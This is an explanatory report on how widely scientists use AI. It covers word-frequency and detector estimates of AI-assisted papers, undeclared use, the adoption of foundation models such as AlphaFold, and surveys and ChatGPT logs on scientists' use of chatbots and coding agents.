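Countries differ even more. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that in 2025 models had assisted with 85% of biomedical papers from South Korea, 82% from China and 28% from the United Kingdom. One explanation is that scientists who write in a second language have more to gain from the help. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025), which applies the mixture model to biomedical papers, fits this explanation. But Kobak and colleagues note that native speakers may use models just as often and be better at spotting and deleting the odd words that models produce, so part of the gap may not be real.

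### Are scientists using models less, or hiding it better?

Some of the best-known marker words have become less common since 2024. In the MDPI articles, 30 of the 80 terms declined in 2025. The table shows the share of articles that contained some of the terms.

| Term | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.5% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| meticulous | 0.4% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| intricate | 1.7% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
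| underscore | 0.8% | 11.7% | 21.0% |
| robust | 16.7% | 28.6% | 41.8% |
| enhance | 28.1% | 52.1% | 65.3% |

The frequency of "delve" fell by more than half in a year, while that of "underscore" nearly doubled. Most of the words that mark AI-assisted writing should have declined together if scientists were giving up language models. Thelwall and Kousha think that authors may be avoiding words known as signs of AI use, that they may have switched to models that favor other words, or that developers may have changed the existing models. "Delve" is the most notorious of these words, which suggests that authors are avoiding it. They may still use "underscore" because it sounds normal in a paper.

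Saad and Ting tested this more directly by measuring marker words in 392 astronomy papers whose authors said they had used a model. Since all of these authors used one, a decline in marker words in their papers can't come from falling use. With these papers as a guide, Saad and Ting estimated that assisted papers had 3.5 times the normal rate of marker words in 2023 and only 1.5 times by 2026.

This difference can greatly distort estimates based on word counts. If models assisted with 87% of papers, and those papers used marker words at 1.5 times the normal rate, the overall rate would be about 44% above normal (0.87 × 0.5). A researcher who assumed the markers were still as strong as in 2023 would estimate that models had assisted with only 17% of papers (0.435 / 2.5).

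The decline of "delve" is therefore much stronger evidence that AI use has become harder to detect than that it has fallen. The exact amount of use in 2026 is less certain. Saad and Ting's estimate for that year relies on 175 papers that declared AI use, and authors who declare it may edit the output differently from those who don't. The estimate for 2025 would rise by 22 percentage points if the declared papers had twice as many marker words as other assisted papers, and fall by 4 points if they had half as many.

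Detectors classify individual passages and don't need a fixed list of words, but they have a similar problem. *SnapJudge* (2026) describes a detector for mathematical writing that is set to give about one false alarm in 10,000. The detector flagged 17.6% of sampled arXiv proofs from August 2026 and 0.008% of those from 2018, 2019 and 2021. This is strong evidence that models now write the text of many proofs in mathematics papers, where word counts had found little.

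Another detector showed a very different trend. According to *MELD* (2026), the share of flagged texts in arXiv's artificial intelligence category fell from 47% in January 2026 to 30% in June. AI researchers are unlikely to have stopped using language models in five months. They may have switched to newer models whose text the detector recognises less well, and a change in the mix of papers could also have contributed.

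Statisticians can correct for a detector's mistakes if they know how often it makes them. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) mentions that Elazar and Antoniak did this for arXiv papers with a standard formula, the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If a detector with almost no false alarms flags 17.6% of proofs but catches only half of the AI-written ones, the true share is about 35%. Researchers can measure the false alarm rate on papers from before ChatGPT. The detection rate is harder to measure because it can change with every new model and as authors learn to delete the signs of AI writing.

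### Declared and detected use

Very few authors say in their papers that they used AI. Saad and Ting found a declaration in 0.81% of astronomy papers from 2025, or about one for every 66 papers that showed signs of language model use. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) found declarations in 76 of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 in various fields, or about 0.1%. Liang and colleagues read 200 computer science preprints from February 2024 and found declarations in two.

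The ratio of 66 to one is less certain than it looks. Saad and Ting checked 150 papers in which they had detected no declaration and found that they hadn't missed any. A sample of that size can only rule out a miss rate above about 2%, which is more than twice the rate of declarations they found. If they did miss 2%, the ratio would be about 19 to one, which is still a very large gap.

Some authors may also declare their AI use where readers can't see it, such as on a journal's submission form. This could help explain why declarations are so rare in published papers, even though only a third of respondents in Springer Nature's survey said they had never disclosed their use.

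AI policies have made little difference so far. He and Bu examined 5,114 journals and found that 70% had an AI policy, which usually required disclosure. AI-assisted writing grew about as much in those journals as in the others. In computer science, 35 of the 65 conferences covered by *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) had disclosure policies. None of the four major societies' policies explained what details authors should give.

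Some authors who don't declare their AI use aren't breaking any rule, because some policies treat help with wording differently from help with research. Nearly all the astronomers who declared their use said it was for grammar, clarity or editing. Other authors may not declare it because they fear for their reputation, a common worry in OUP's survey. Counts of declarations are therefore almost useless for measuring how many scientists use AI.

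### Use that leaves no trace in the text

Marker words miss many papers that a model helped with. In an earlier conference paper, *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers?* (2025), Kousha and Thelwall looked at papers that acknowledged using ChatGPT. About 70% had none of the 12 marker terms in their title or abstract. Some authors may have used ChatGPT only on the main text, or for something other than writing.

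Scientists can also pick up words like "underscore" from papers they read, without using a model themselves. Kobak and colleagues expect this effect to be much smaller and slower than that of models editing text directly, but it will grow as more of what scientists read comes from models. It would make word counts overstate AI use, while careful editing of model output makes them understate it.

A larger gap is that these estimates don't measure AI use in work other than writing. A biologist can have an agent write all her analysis code, and her paper will still look human-written if she describes the results in her own words. A colleague who does everything by hand but has ChatGPT fix the English may be counted as an AI user. Methods sections have the fewest traces of AI, even though models may have written the code for the work they describe. The estimates also miss specialised models such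 as AlphaFold, which don't write prose.

Detecting AI-written text does not show whether a model came up with the ideas. A flagged proof may be a mathematician's own argument that a model wrote up, and detectors will miss an argument that a model found if the mathematician rewrites it. Researchers can link signs of AI use in the text to other outcomes. For example, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that scientists who use language models produce more manuscripts. But to learn how much of the research itself scientists hand over to AI, researchers have to ask them or look at records of how people use the tools.

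## How far have specialised AI models spread as research methods?

Scientists seldom mention a chatbot that corrected their English, but they usually describe a model that produced or analysed their data, because readers need to know this to judge the results. The methods described in papers are therefore better evidence of AI's role in the research itself than the papers' wording is. By this measure, AI is spreading quickly from a low level. In most fields, fewer than 5% of the 2024 papers that described a method used AI as a method, although publishers' surveys from that year found that at least 37% of researchers used AI for their work.

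### Telling use from mention

The first large studies searched titles and abstracts for AI terms. By that measure, AI-related publications increased about 14-fold between 1985 and 2022. Duede, Dolan and colleagues (2024) warned in *Oil & Water?* that this growth doesn't make AI ubiquitous, because it could be happening in a few subfields. Stefano Bianchini and colleagues saw a broader reach, describing AI as an emerging "general method of invention" in work from 2022 and 2024 cited by Codreanu and colleagues. A word search can't show how widely AI is used as a research method, because it counts a radiologist's paper that uses a neural network the same way as an ethicist's paper that objects to one.

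Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, tried to separate works that used AI from those that only mentioned it. They covered 227 million works from 1960 to 2024 in OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly publications. A small language model first copied out the sentences in each abstract that described the study's methods. Then, given only those sentences, it listed the methods and labelled each one as AI or not. If an abstract opens with a remark that deep learning has changed cardiology, then reports a logistic regression on 400 patients, a word search would count the paper as using AI. The two-step classifier should not, because the first step should leave out the remark.

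Five people labelled 911 abstracts by hand to test the classifier, with three reading each abstract. They agreed with 83% of the classifier's AI labels, and it found 96% of the works they considered AI-based. The works it mislabelled as AI included reviews that discussed AI without using it and works with phrases such as "artificial limb".

The 96% is probably too high for the whole collection. The classifier had labelled about a third of the test abstracts as AI-based, but such papers are rare in most fields. In a field where it labels 4% of papers as AI-based, if 1% of the remaining papers also used AI, it would have missed about a fifth of the AI-based work.

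Abstracts also leave out many methods. Castro-Torres and colleagues therefore ran a similar classifier on the methods sections of about 348,000 articles in PLOS ONE, a journal that covers all the sciences. It found AI in 7.6% of the articles, compared with 2.1% from the abstracts alone. The true level across science is probably between the abstract and full-text estimates, since PLOS ONE publishes mainly data-driven studies and nobody checked the full-text labels by hand.

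### Growth since 2015

The table gives AI-based works as a share of the works that described any method. The last two columns show how much the PLOS ONE abstracts leave out.

| Domain | AI-based, 2024 | Leading field, 2024 | PLOS ONE abstracts, all years | PLOS ONE full texts, all years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences and engineering | 10.7% | Computer science, 23.5% | 5.0% | 17.0% |
| Life sciences | 4.4% | Neuroscience, 10% | 1.6% | 7.1% |
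| Health sciences | 3.8% | Cardiology, 5.4% | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Social sciences and humanities | 2.8% | Business and management, 5.7% | 2.4% | 11.2% |

In the physical sciences and engineering, the share had reached about 1% by the 1990s. It rose slowly until around 2015 and then rapidly, and the other domains saw the same acceleration about a year later. Since then, growth has been roughly exponential in nearly every field, with mathematics the main exception. Between 2005 and 2024, the share rose more than tenfold in 17 of the 46 fields. It rose least, about threefold, in control and systems engineering, which had started early and still has the second-highest share.

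Counting abstracts that mention AI probably overstates this growth. In PLOS ONE, the share of articles with AI in the abstract rose 4.2-fold, from 1.1% up to 2019 to 4.6% in 2020–2024. The share with AI in the methods section rose only 2.2-fold, from 5.6% to 12.4%. Authors who use AI have apparently become more likely to name it in the abstract, perhaps because they use it for more central parts of the study or have noticed that mentioning it attracts readers.

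Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) counts about 80,150 AI publications in the natural sciences in 2025, 26% more than in 2024. It puts AI's share of scientific output at 5.8 to 8.8%, depending on the field, up from less than 1% in 2010.

Rich countries publish the most AI-based work per person, but such work makes up the largest share of national research output in a belt of countries from Indonesia to Algeria. Castro-Torres and colleagues think some of these countries are concentrating their research resources on AI.

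### A few topics close to computer science

Within a field, AI-based papers cover a narrower range of subjects than other papers. In most fields, the share of AI-based papers that fall within their five most common topics is about 20 percentage points higher than the equivalent share for other papers. Almost 75% of AI-based papers cite at least one computer science publication, compared with under 30% of the rest. Between a third and a half of AI-based papers also report a linear model, such as a logistic regression, versus about a quarter of other papers.

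Castro-Torres and colleagues conclude that AI has not yet changed how most scientists investigate the world. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied a separate set of natural science papers and also found that AI-based research covers a narrower range of topics.

The citations and linear models only weakly support that conclusion. A biologist who uses a neural network will normally cite the paper that introduced it, which is often a computer science paper. Linear models are a common benchmark for testing whether an AI method is worth using. The narrow range of topics is better evidence, but OpenAlex defines some topics by their method, such as machine learning in materials science, and AI-based papers will cluster in those by definition.

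Journals also retract AI-based papers more often in the social sciences and in nearly all health fields. In dentistry, for example, the estimated rates are 0.92 retractions per 1,000 AI-based works and 0.44 per 1,000 others. The pattern is mixed in the life sciences, and AI-based papers don't have the highest rate in most of the physical sciences and engineering. This suggests that the higher rates come more from how some fields use AI than from the methods themselves.

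### Foundation models

Foundation models are large models that developers train once, at considerable cost, and that others can then adapt to many uses. They include language models, image-recognition models and some specialised models, such as AlphaFold. *The Rapid Growth of AI Foundation Model Usage in Science* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tracked the use of 1,942 foundation models through the papers that cite them. The study used a language model to classify each citation, based on three sentences of text, by whether the citing paper only mentioned the foundation model, used it unchanged or customised it with further training. Counting every citing paper as a user would have overestimated use by 141%.

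Adoption, meaning use or customisation, rose from 0.03% of all publications in 2015 to 1.4% in 2024. A revised version of the paper, retitled *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, gives 0.06% and 1.5%. On either set of figures, adoption doubled every one and a half to two years.

These shares are much lower than those of Castro-Torres and colleagues, partly because they leave out models that scientists train from scratch and partly because they include papers with no method. The shares also miss some use of foundation models, because they rely on citations to a model's publication and about a fifth of the models don't have one.

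The revision changed the figures for individual fields more than the overall trend.

| Field | Adoption, 2024 (first version) | Adoption, 2024 (revised) | Most-adopted model (share of the field's adoptions, revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistics | 34% | 38% | BERT-Large (26%) |
| Computer science | 18% | 19% | ResNet-152 (12%) |
| Engineering | 4.6% | 4.3% | ResNet-152 (14%) |
| Biology | 2.8% | 1.7% | AlphaFold 2 (41%) |
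| Medicine | 1.5% | 1.0% | ResNet-152 (14%) |
| Chemistry | 1.4% | 0.9% | AlphaFold 2 (56%) |
| Physics | 1.0% | 0.5% | ResNet-152 (16%) |

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018, and ResNet-152 is an image-recognition model from 2015. Linguists and computer scientists study such models as well as use them, which helps explain their lead.

Growth has differed widely between fields. In the three years to 2024, use of foundation models grew by more than 100% a year in biology and more than 160% a year in chemistry, both from a very small base. It grew by 13 to 19% a year in computer science and 7 to 10% in engineering. Engineering's growth had therefore slowed while fewer than one paper in twenty used a foundation model.

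### Why do scientists use smaller models?

AI developers usually measure a model's size by counting its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Trišović and colleagues found that the median foundation model built in 2013 was 7.7 times as large as the median one that scientists adopted, and that this ratio had risen to 26 by 2024.

The gap widened unevenly. Until 2018, scientists typically used larger models than developers were building, because they favoured image models that were big for their time. The ratio was only 1.8 five years before it reached 26. The revised paper compares means instead of medians. On average, the models scientists adopted in 2015 were 5.4 times as large as those developers built, but by 2024 developers' models were 6.9 times as large as the ones scientists adopted. Both versions show developers' models outgrowing those that scientists use, but the size of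 the gap depends heavily on the measure.

One possible reason is slow diffusion. In most fields, the average model is three to six years old when a paper that uses it appears. Part of that delay is the time it takes to do and publish the research, and the delay is getting shorter for language models. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked how often papers used each of 62 language models as part of their method. Use peaked 4.0 years after release for models from 2019, 2.0 years for those from 2022 and 1.5 years for those from 2023. Some of this drop must be due to the data ending in 2025, too early to show a 2023 model peaking after four years. But Trišović found the same trend after varying the minimum time since a model's release, so the cut-off is unlikely to explain all of it.

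Scientists may also lack the money or skill to run large models, an explanation Trišović and colleagues find plausible. Papers that use larger models tend to have more authors, as one would expect if those models require more resources. About 92% of the models scientists adopted were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and modify them. But scientists can also pay a developer for access to a very large closed model without buying any hardware. Use of closed models grew by 336% a year from 2020 to 2023, though from a low base. Tight budgets are a bigger obstacle to customising a model than to running one, because training takes much more memory and computing power.

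A third possibility is that scientists choose smaller models because these suit their work, and the mix of models supports this. Language models make up 52% of the foundation models that developers build but only 23% of those that scientists adopt. For image models, the figures are 19% and 65%. Image models are usually much smaller than language models, so comparing the sizes of built and adopted models is partly a comparison between two kinds of tool. If 60% of adoptions are of small image models, the median adopted model will be small even if all the others are of the largest language model available.

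Small models can also be the best for a task. AlphaFold 2 has only about 93 million parameters, fewer than many language models from 2019. According to the science chapter of the *AI Index Report 2026*, a protein model with 111 million parameters outperformed the previous leading methods. Villalobos and Atanasov, in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, describe rapid scaling of biology models from 2017 to 2021 and then a marked slowdown. Psychologists and linguists, who often work with text, have moved to larger models faster than most other scientists.

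Scientists also choose some models out of habit. VGG16, an image model from 2014, accounts for 7% of adoptions in engineering, although it is larger and less accurate than ResNet-152, which came out a year later. The age of the models scientists use is therefore better evidence of slow diffusion than their size. The 26-fold gap mostly reflects a difference between the kinds of model developers build and the kinds scientists need.

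Trišović and colleagues suspect that scientists lose something by using small models. In papers since 2020, a tenfold increase in model size was associated with 1.3 times as many citations and with publication in journals whose articles are cited more often, as measured by impact factor. They adjusted for the year of publication, but better-funded teams may both use larger models and write more widely cited papers for other reasons. Model size explained only about 15% of the variation in citations and 5% of the variation in impact factors.

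### Google's inventory of specialised models

Codreanu and colleagues compiled an inventory of specialised models for a study by Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The models cover work from protein structure prediction to materials discovery and weather forecasting. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) puts the total at 2,690. Scientific papers cite these models heavily. The tasks of specialised models overlap little with those of language models, as scientists mainly use specialised models to predict, simulate, classify or generate data, and language models for coding, general analysis and writing.

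An inventory of specialised AI models shows which ones scientists could use, but not how much they use them. Use is far more concentrated than supply. Trišović and colleagues found 289 different foundation models in biology papers, but AlphaFold 2 alone accounted for 41% of adoptions.

The scientists surveyed for the same study used specialised models about as much as coding assistants. Hall writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the researchers recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

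### AlphaFold

Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 2 and its code in July 2021. It also opened a database of predicted structures, so biologists could look up a protein's structure without running the model. The database began with 360,000 structures from 21 organisms and held 214 million by 2022, according to *AlphaFold two years on* (Google DeepMind, 2024).

Experimental structural biologists were among AlphaFold's early users, even though it might have been expected to replace their work. They deposit the structures they determine in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive. By January 2023, 18 months after AlphaFold's code came out, the PDB contained about 850 entries from papers that used it. This was a small share of the new entries, as the archive was growing by more than 10,000 structures a year, but a structure can take years to determine and publish.

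Over 60% of the 850 structures came from cryo-electron microscopy, in which researchers freeze a protein, image it from many angles and combine the images into a three-dimensional map. They then fit the protein's atoms into the map, which is hard where the map is blurred. A predicted structure gives them a starting point. AlphaFold could spread quickly among these laboratories because it sped up one step and left the rest of their procedure unchanged. The count of entries can't show whether these laboratories determined more structures as a result.

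AlphaFold has since spread well beyond structural biology. It is the most-adopted foundation model in biology and chemistry and accounts for 11% of adoptions in materials science, but its share of all research is modest. If AlphaFold 2 accounts for 41% of adoptions in biology, and 1.7 to 2.8% of biology papers adopt a foundation model, then roughly 1% of biology papers use AlphaFold 2 as a method. This estimate excludes biologists who look up a structure in the AlphaFold database without citing the model.

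AlphaFold also seems to have changed whom structural biologists work with. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) estimates its effect on their collaboration with computer scientists, using 2019 as the baseline. There was no significant effect in 2020, when the code for AlphaFold 2 was not yet public. The estimated effect shrank between 2022 and 2024. The study attributes this to simpler software, better tutorials and a web version of AlphaFold 3, which let biologists manage without a computer scientist. Scientists in other fields may also have begun working with computer scientists more often after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, which would make structural biologists stand out less even if their own habits had not changed.

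## What do scientists have AI do, and how many use agents?

Scientists mostly use language models to help them read, write and program, and rarely ask them to do a whole piece of research. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million ChatGPT messages about scientific work, of which only 0.4% were requests to carry out research from start to finish. Agents can do much more without further instruction, but in the survey for Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), only 20% of social scientists regularly used a coding agent in early 2026.

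### What scientists ask for

Liao and colleagues all work for OpenAI, one as a contractor. They studied 1,819 academics in ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, a programme that gives scientists free access to OpenAI's most advanced models. Between 20 August and 22 September 2026, these scientists sent 580,186 messages about their research, or about nine a day each. Some were ordinary chats and others were instructions to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. To protect privacy, an automatic classifier sorted the messages by research activity and nobody read them.

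Reading and learning accounted for 27.7% of the average scientist's messages, and writing and communication for 26.9%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026). Over a quarter of the scientists used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, although many journals restrict or forbid this in peer review, as 许 (2026) notes in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* ("580,000 ChatGPT messages reveal how scientists use AI").

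The number of messages is a poor measure of the amount of work, because a question about a technical term counts as one message and so does an instruction that takes Codex an hour to carry out. The few requests for complete research may therefore account for more than 0.4% of the work. The classifier's labels also can't be checked, because nobody read the messages, and its mistakes matter most for rare requests. If it wrongly labeled just 0.2% of the other messages as requests for complete research, half of the 0.4% would be errors.

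The scientists in the study had all applied for more access to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) reports more than 13,000 applications, covering up to 65,000 researchers, and a plan to award the first 10,000 places by lottery. A lottery makes the winners typical of the applicants, but the applicants were probably keener on AI than most scientists. Even these keen users, with free access, rarely asked ChatGPT to do a whole study, so other scientists probably do so even less. Some may have used another company's agent for whole studies, which OpenAI's records would not include.

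OpenAI also had an interest in the result. The study appeared on OpenAI's *Science* news page on 16 November 2026, alongside an announcement that the programme would expand to 200,000 researchers.

Google's logs cover far more people but include much that isn't science. Codreanu and colleagues, most of whom work for Google, began with 15 million interactions with Gemini through its app, AI Mode and the interface that other software uses to access the model. One classifier removed private and educational use. The team then kept only the occupations in which most research takes place, and a second classifier picked out the scientific work. The team found that scientific occupations account for a larger share of Gemini use than of employment. That supports the view that scientists are early adopters, although the result depends on how well software can guess people's jobs from what they type.

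One company's logs can also misrepresent what scientists do with AI. If a biologist writes with ChatGPT and programs with Gemini, OpenAI's logs will show only the writing. Agreement between datasets is therefore useful, and they do agree on some points. In an earlier OpenAI report, which Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026) covered in January, writing and communication was also the most common use, and analysis and calculation the least common. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) studies that company's own customers, covering 207,000 research sessions with Claude.

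Surveys of scientists who work with data rank these uses differently. Among the social scientists in Anthropic's survey, writing code was the most common use of AI. About 97% of those who used coding agents had AI write code, as did 77% of the other AI users. Editing prose came next, followed by getting advice on methods and background on earlier research. Only a third of AI users had ever used it to draft prose.

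These results are compatible with OpenAI's, because the survey counted people while OpenAI counted messages. In the survey, a sociologist who asks for a script twice a year counts as much as one who asks every day. The survey also covered only quantitative social scientists, nearly all of whom have data to analyse, and the seven fields that Liao and colleagues compared don't include the social sciences.

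Scientists who program tend to give AI small, practical jobs. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) collected 527 accounts from researchers, each describing one recent programming task they had used AI for. Handling data, making charts, debugging, scientific computing and statistical analysis made up 76% of the classifiable accounts. A typical task might be reshaping a table so that a statistics package will accept it. The researchers wrote these accounts in July and August 2025, before many of them had tried an agent.

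### Who comes up with the ideas?

About 68% of the scientists in OpenAI's study used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas. To be counted, a scientist had to send at least three such messages during the study, when the average scientist sent more than 300 messages. The figure therefore shows how widespread this use is, but not how large a role ChatGPT plays in developing ideas.

*科学家拿AI干什么？* ("What do scientists use AI for?"), a 2026 article on the Chinese technology site 智东西, breaks down scientists' messages to ChatGPT about ideas. In about 36% of these messages, the scientist already had an idea and asked ChatGPT to improve it. In another 35%, the scientist supplied a specific question for ChatGPT to help with. In 23%, the scientist asked ChatGPT to propose research questions, and the remaining 6% fit none of these groups.

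Scientists therefore provided the starting point about three times as often as they asked for one. Liao and colleagues found that scientists often ask for suggestions while they are still looking for a direction, but once they are developing a particular question, they usually bring their own idea and ask ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it.

The logs don't record what happened to the suggestions. According to 许, Liao told *Nature* that it is still unknown how many of the AI's ideas end up in finished papers and how much influence they have. Elisabeth Bik, a research integrity consultant, worried that scientists who get their ideas from AI will crowd into the same popular topics. Her concern fits the tilt towards safer questions that scientists reported in Google's survey. But they were describing their own impressions, and competition for grants can also make scientists cautious.

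### How much do scientists check?

Liao and colleagues measured how often scientists followed up on a request by asking ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output. They counted only the scientist's next message about a scientific task, and only if it came in the same conversation within seven days. On average, 31.8% of requests led to a follow-up. The rate was highest for writing and communication, at 38%, and was 34% for both research software and analysing evidence and theory. Within the same kind of task, scientists followed up more often when the request required more scientific expertise.

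Scientists may also have checked some of the other two-thirds without sending a message. A chemist might, for example, compare an answer with a textbook, find it correct and close the window. And a request to shorten a paragraph counts as a follow-up even if the chemist never considered whether the paragraph was true. The measure is therefore better evidence that scientists stay involved than of how carefully they check.

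In a survey of 251 people in the programme, 45.4% named the time needed to check and correct AI output as a difficulty, more than named any other. Codreanu and colleagues also found that scientists spend substantial time verifying AI output.

The checks are often informal. In 52.8% of the accounts that O'Brien and colleagues collected, the researcher mentioned running the AI's code to see whether it worked. Only 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned review by another person. Running code catches many mistakes, but a script that silently drops every patient with a missing blood test may run without errors and still give the wrong average for the whole trial.

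The researchers' confidence in their own checking was not reliably related to the methods they reported. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in their own ability to do the task. Less experienced programmers trusted the AI more than themselves, while experienced ones trusted themselves more. The researchers were reporting from memory, and some may have run tests without mentioning them, but forgetting is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 53% and 3%.

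### How much time do they think they save?

OpenAI's respondents estimated that the same work, at the same quality, would take 1.9 times as long without AI, averaged over eight kinds of research activity. That is a time saving of about 47%. The estimate was highest for writing research software, at 2.83 times (about 65% saved), and lowest for research administration, at 1.35 times (about 26%). The scientists in Google's survey reported saving almost 7 hours a week with AI.

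These answers look very different. If everything a scientist does in a 45-hour week would take 1.9 times as long without AI, then AI is saving her about 40 hours a week, nearly six times the figure in Google's survey. The answers probably differ because AI plays no part in most of her week, which may include lab work, teaching and meetings.

If so, the two figures together give a rough idea of depth of use. Let x be the number of hours a week that she now spends on work with AI. Without AI, the same work would take 1.9x hours, so AI saves her 0.9x. For a saving of 7 hours,

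0.9x = 7, so x = 7.8 hours.

AI would then be involved in about 17% of her working week. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different people and the 1.9 gives every kind of activity equal weight. It is probably also too high for scientists in general. Both groups of respondents probably use AI more than most scientists do, because OpenAI's had applied for access and agreed to answer questions about AI, and Google recruited its respondents through online panels.

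People may also be wrong about how much time they save. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville told *Nature* that people are bad at judging their own productivity, and that AI enthusiasts are even worse. O'Brien and colleagues cite one experiment in which AI made programmers substantially faster and another in which it slowed down experienced open-source developers. The ranking of tasks is probably more reliable than the exact ratios, because someone who overestimates the gain on every task can still tell that AI helps more with code than with administration.

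Google's respondents said that they put most of the saved time back into research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, as one would expect if AI speeds up thinking and computing more than experiments. If a laboratory that can test ten hypotheses a month starts producing fifteen, its backlog will grow by five a month. A longer backlog may still help the laboratory pick better experiments, but the laboratory will not run more of them without more staff or equipment. When OpenAI asked what limited respondents' research, 51.8% chose a lack of time or staff, 43.8% a lack of funding and 25.5% difficulty in validating or reproducing results.

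They were nevertheless optimistic. OpenAI asked them to imagine an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI. Of the 250 who answered, 97.6% expected AI to bring it forward, 72% by at least three years and 21.6% by at least seven. Mathematicians and statisticians were the most hopeful, with 31% expecting the discovery within three years, compared with 10% of engineers. Of the reasons respondents gave for their optimism, 52% concerned finishing research tasks faster and 23% finding more promising questions. These answers show what keen users expect, but they aren't evidence that discoveries are already coming sooner.

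### How many scientists use agents?

A chatbot can write a script for a regression, but the researcher has to run it and paste any error message back into the chat. Given a dataset and a question, a coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex can write the analysis, run it, correct its mistakes, interpret the results and try again.

In late February and March 2026, Thomas Lyttelton, Maxim Massenkoff and Nathan Wilmers surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists for Anthropic. About 81% had used generative AI in their research, but only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week.

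Part of this gap arises because the questions counted use differently. The 81% includes people who had tried ChatGPT just once, while the 20% excludes people who had tried Claude Code just once. A survey of public policy researchers allows a fairer comparison. The Association for Public Policy Analysis and Management (APPAM), an American professional body, surveyed 322 of its members in April and May 2026. According to PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026), 84% had used a general AI assistant for research or policy analysis in the past year, but only 29% had used AI coding tools. About 19% had used specialised research AI, and 8% had connected their own software to a model.

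Nearly two-thirds of the APPAM members used a general assistant every week. If the same was true of the social scientists in Anthropic's survey, about three times as many of them regularly used chatbots as regularly used agents. That gap is still wide, but smaller than the one between 81% and 20%.

| Survey | Date | Chatbots and general AI | Agents and coding tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, researchers who program | July–August 2025 | ChatGPT was the main tool for 61.7% | Claude Code was the main tool for 1.4% |
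| Anthropic, quantitative social scientists | February–March 2026 | 81% had ever used generative AI for research | 20% used a coding agent more than once a week |
| PolicyViz, on APPAM members | April–May 2026 | 84% in the past year; nearly two-thirds weekly | 29% had used AI coding tools |

The three surveys covered different groups and used different questions, so the table doesn't give a growth rate. "AI coding tools" can also include software that only completes lines of code as the researcher types, so fewer than 29% of APPAM members may have used an agent. Still, use of agents probably grew quickly between the summer of 2025, when Claude Code was rare as a main tool, and the following March, when about 17% of the social scientists used it regularly (86% of the 20%).

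The 20% may be too high for quantitative social scientists as a whole. Lyttelton and his coauthors recruited people for a study of AI and research work that offered some of them free use of Claude Code. A notice posted by Columbia Economics, apparently for the same study, promised half the participants two months of access, with accounts donated by Anthropic. Such an offer attracts people curious about AI. However, the respondents were fairly similar to an earlier group who received a more general invitation, which suggests that the offer did not completely change who responded.

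The question may also have missed some users because it covered only agents that run in the command line, a text window for typing instructions to a computer, and not those in desktop apps. Such apps were new. Anthropic had released Claude Cowork only a month before the survey, and OpenAI released its Codex app after the survey began.

Use of agents also varied much more between groups than use of AI in general. About 39% of economists used a coding agent regularly, compared with 25% of political scientists and 4 to 6% of researchers in education, communication and public health. Economists made up about a fifth of the sample but roughly two-fifths of the agent users, so a survey with a smaller share of economists would have found a lower overall rate of agent use.

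Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used coding agents, more than twice the share of tenured professors. Researchers at top universities were 40% more likely to use them than researchers elsewhere. People with typically male names were about twice as likely to use them as people with typically female names, and the gap remained among people in the same discipline and at the same career stage. The gap was slightly larger among people who had already tried AI for research, so it can't be only because fewer women have tried AI.

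Agent users reported posting about 75% more working papers in the previous six months than other researchers in the same discipline and at the same career stage. They had also started about 10% more projects and applied for more grants, but did not appear to have submitted more papers to journals. Productive researchers may have been the first to take up agents, in which case they would have posted more papers anyway. The study includes an experiment that gives randomly selected researchers access to Claude Code, which should better test whether agents increase output.

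*The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software* (2026) reports a search of 18,247 scientific software projects that found traces of agents (configuration files, messages or automated accounts) in only 58, or 0.32%. The search would have missed agent-written code that scientists saved under their own names. Projects that nobody updates can't show signs of new tools, and many analysis scripts are never made public. The result is better evidence about established software than about how many scientists use agents.

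Any count of agent users also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) reports that the share of projects with agent activity on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, had more than doubled since late 2025. Most of those projects are unrelated to science, but scientists use the same agents, so the 20% figure from March is probably too low for the end of 2026.

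### AI research workbenches

AI companies have started to package agents for scientists who don't want to work in a command line. On 30 June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Science, a workbench that combines an agent with tools and software for fields such as genomics and structural biology. For *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, Mackenzie interviewed three scientists who had used it, two of whom Anthropic had given early access.

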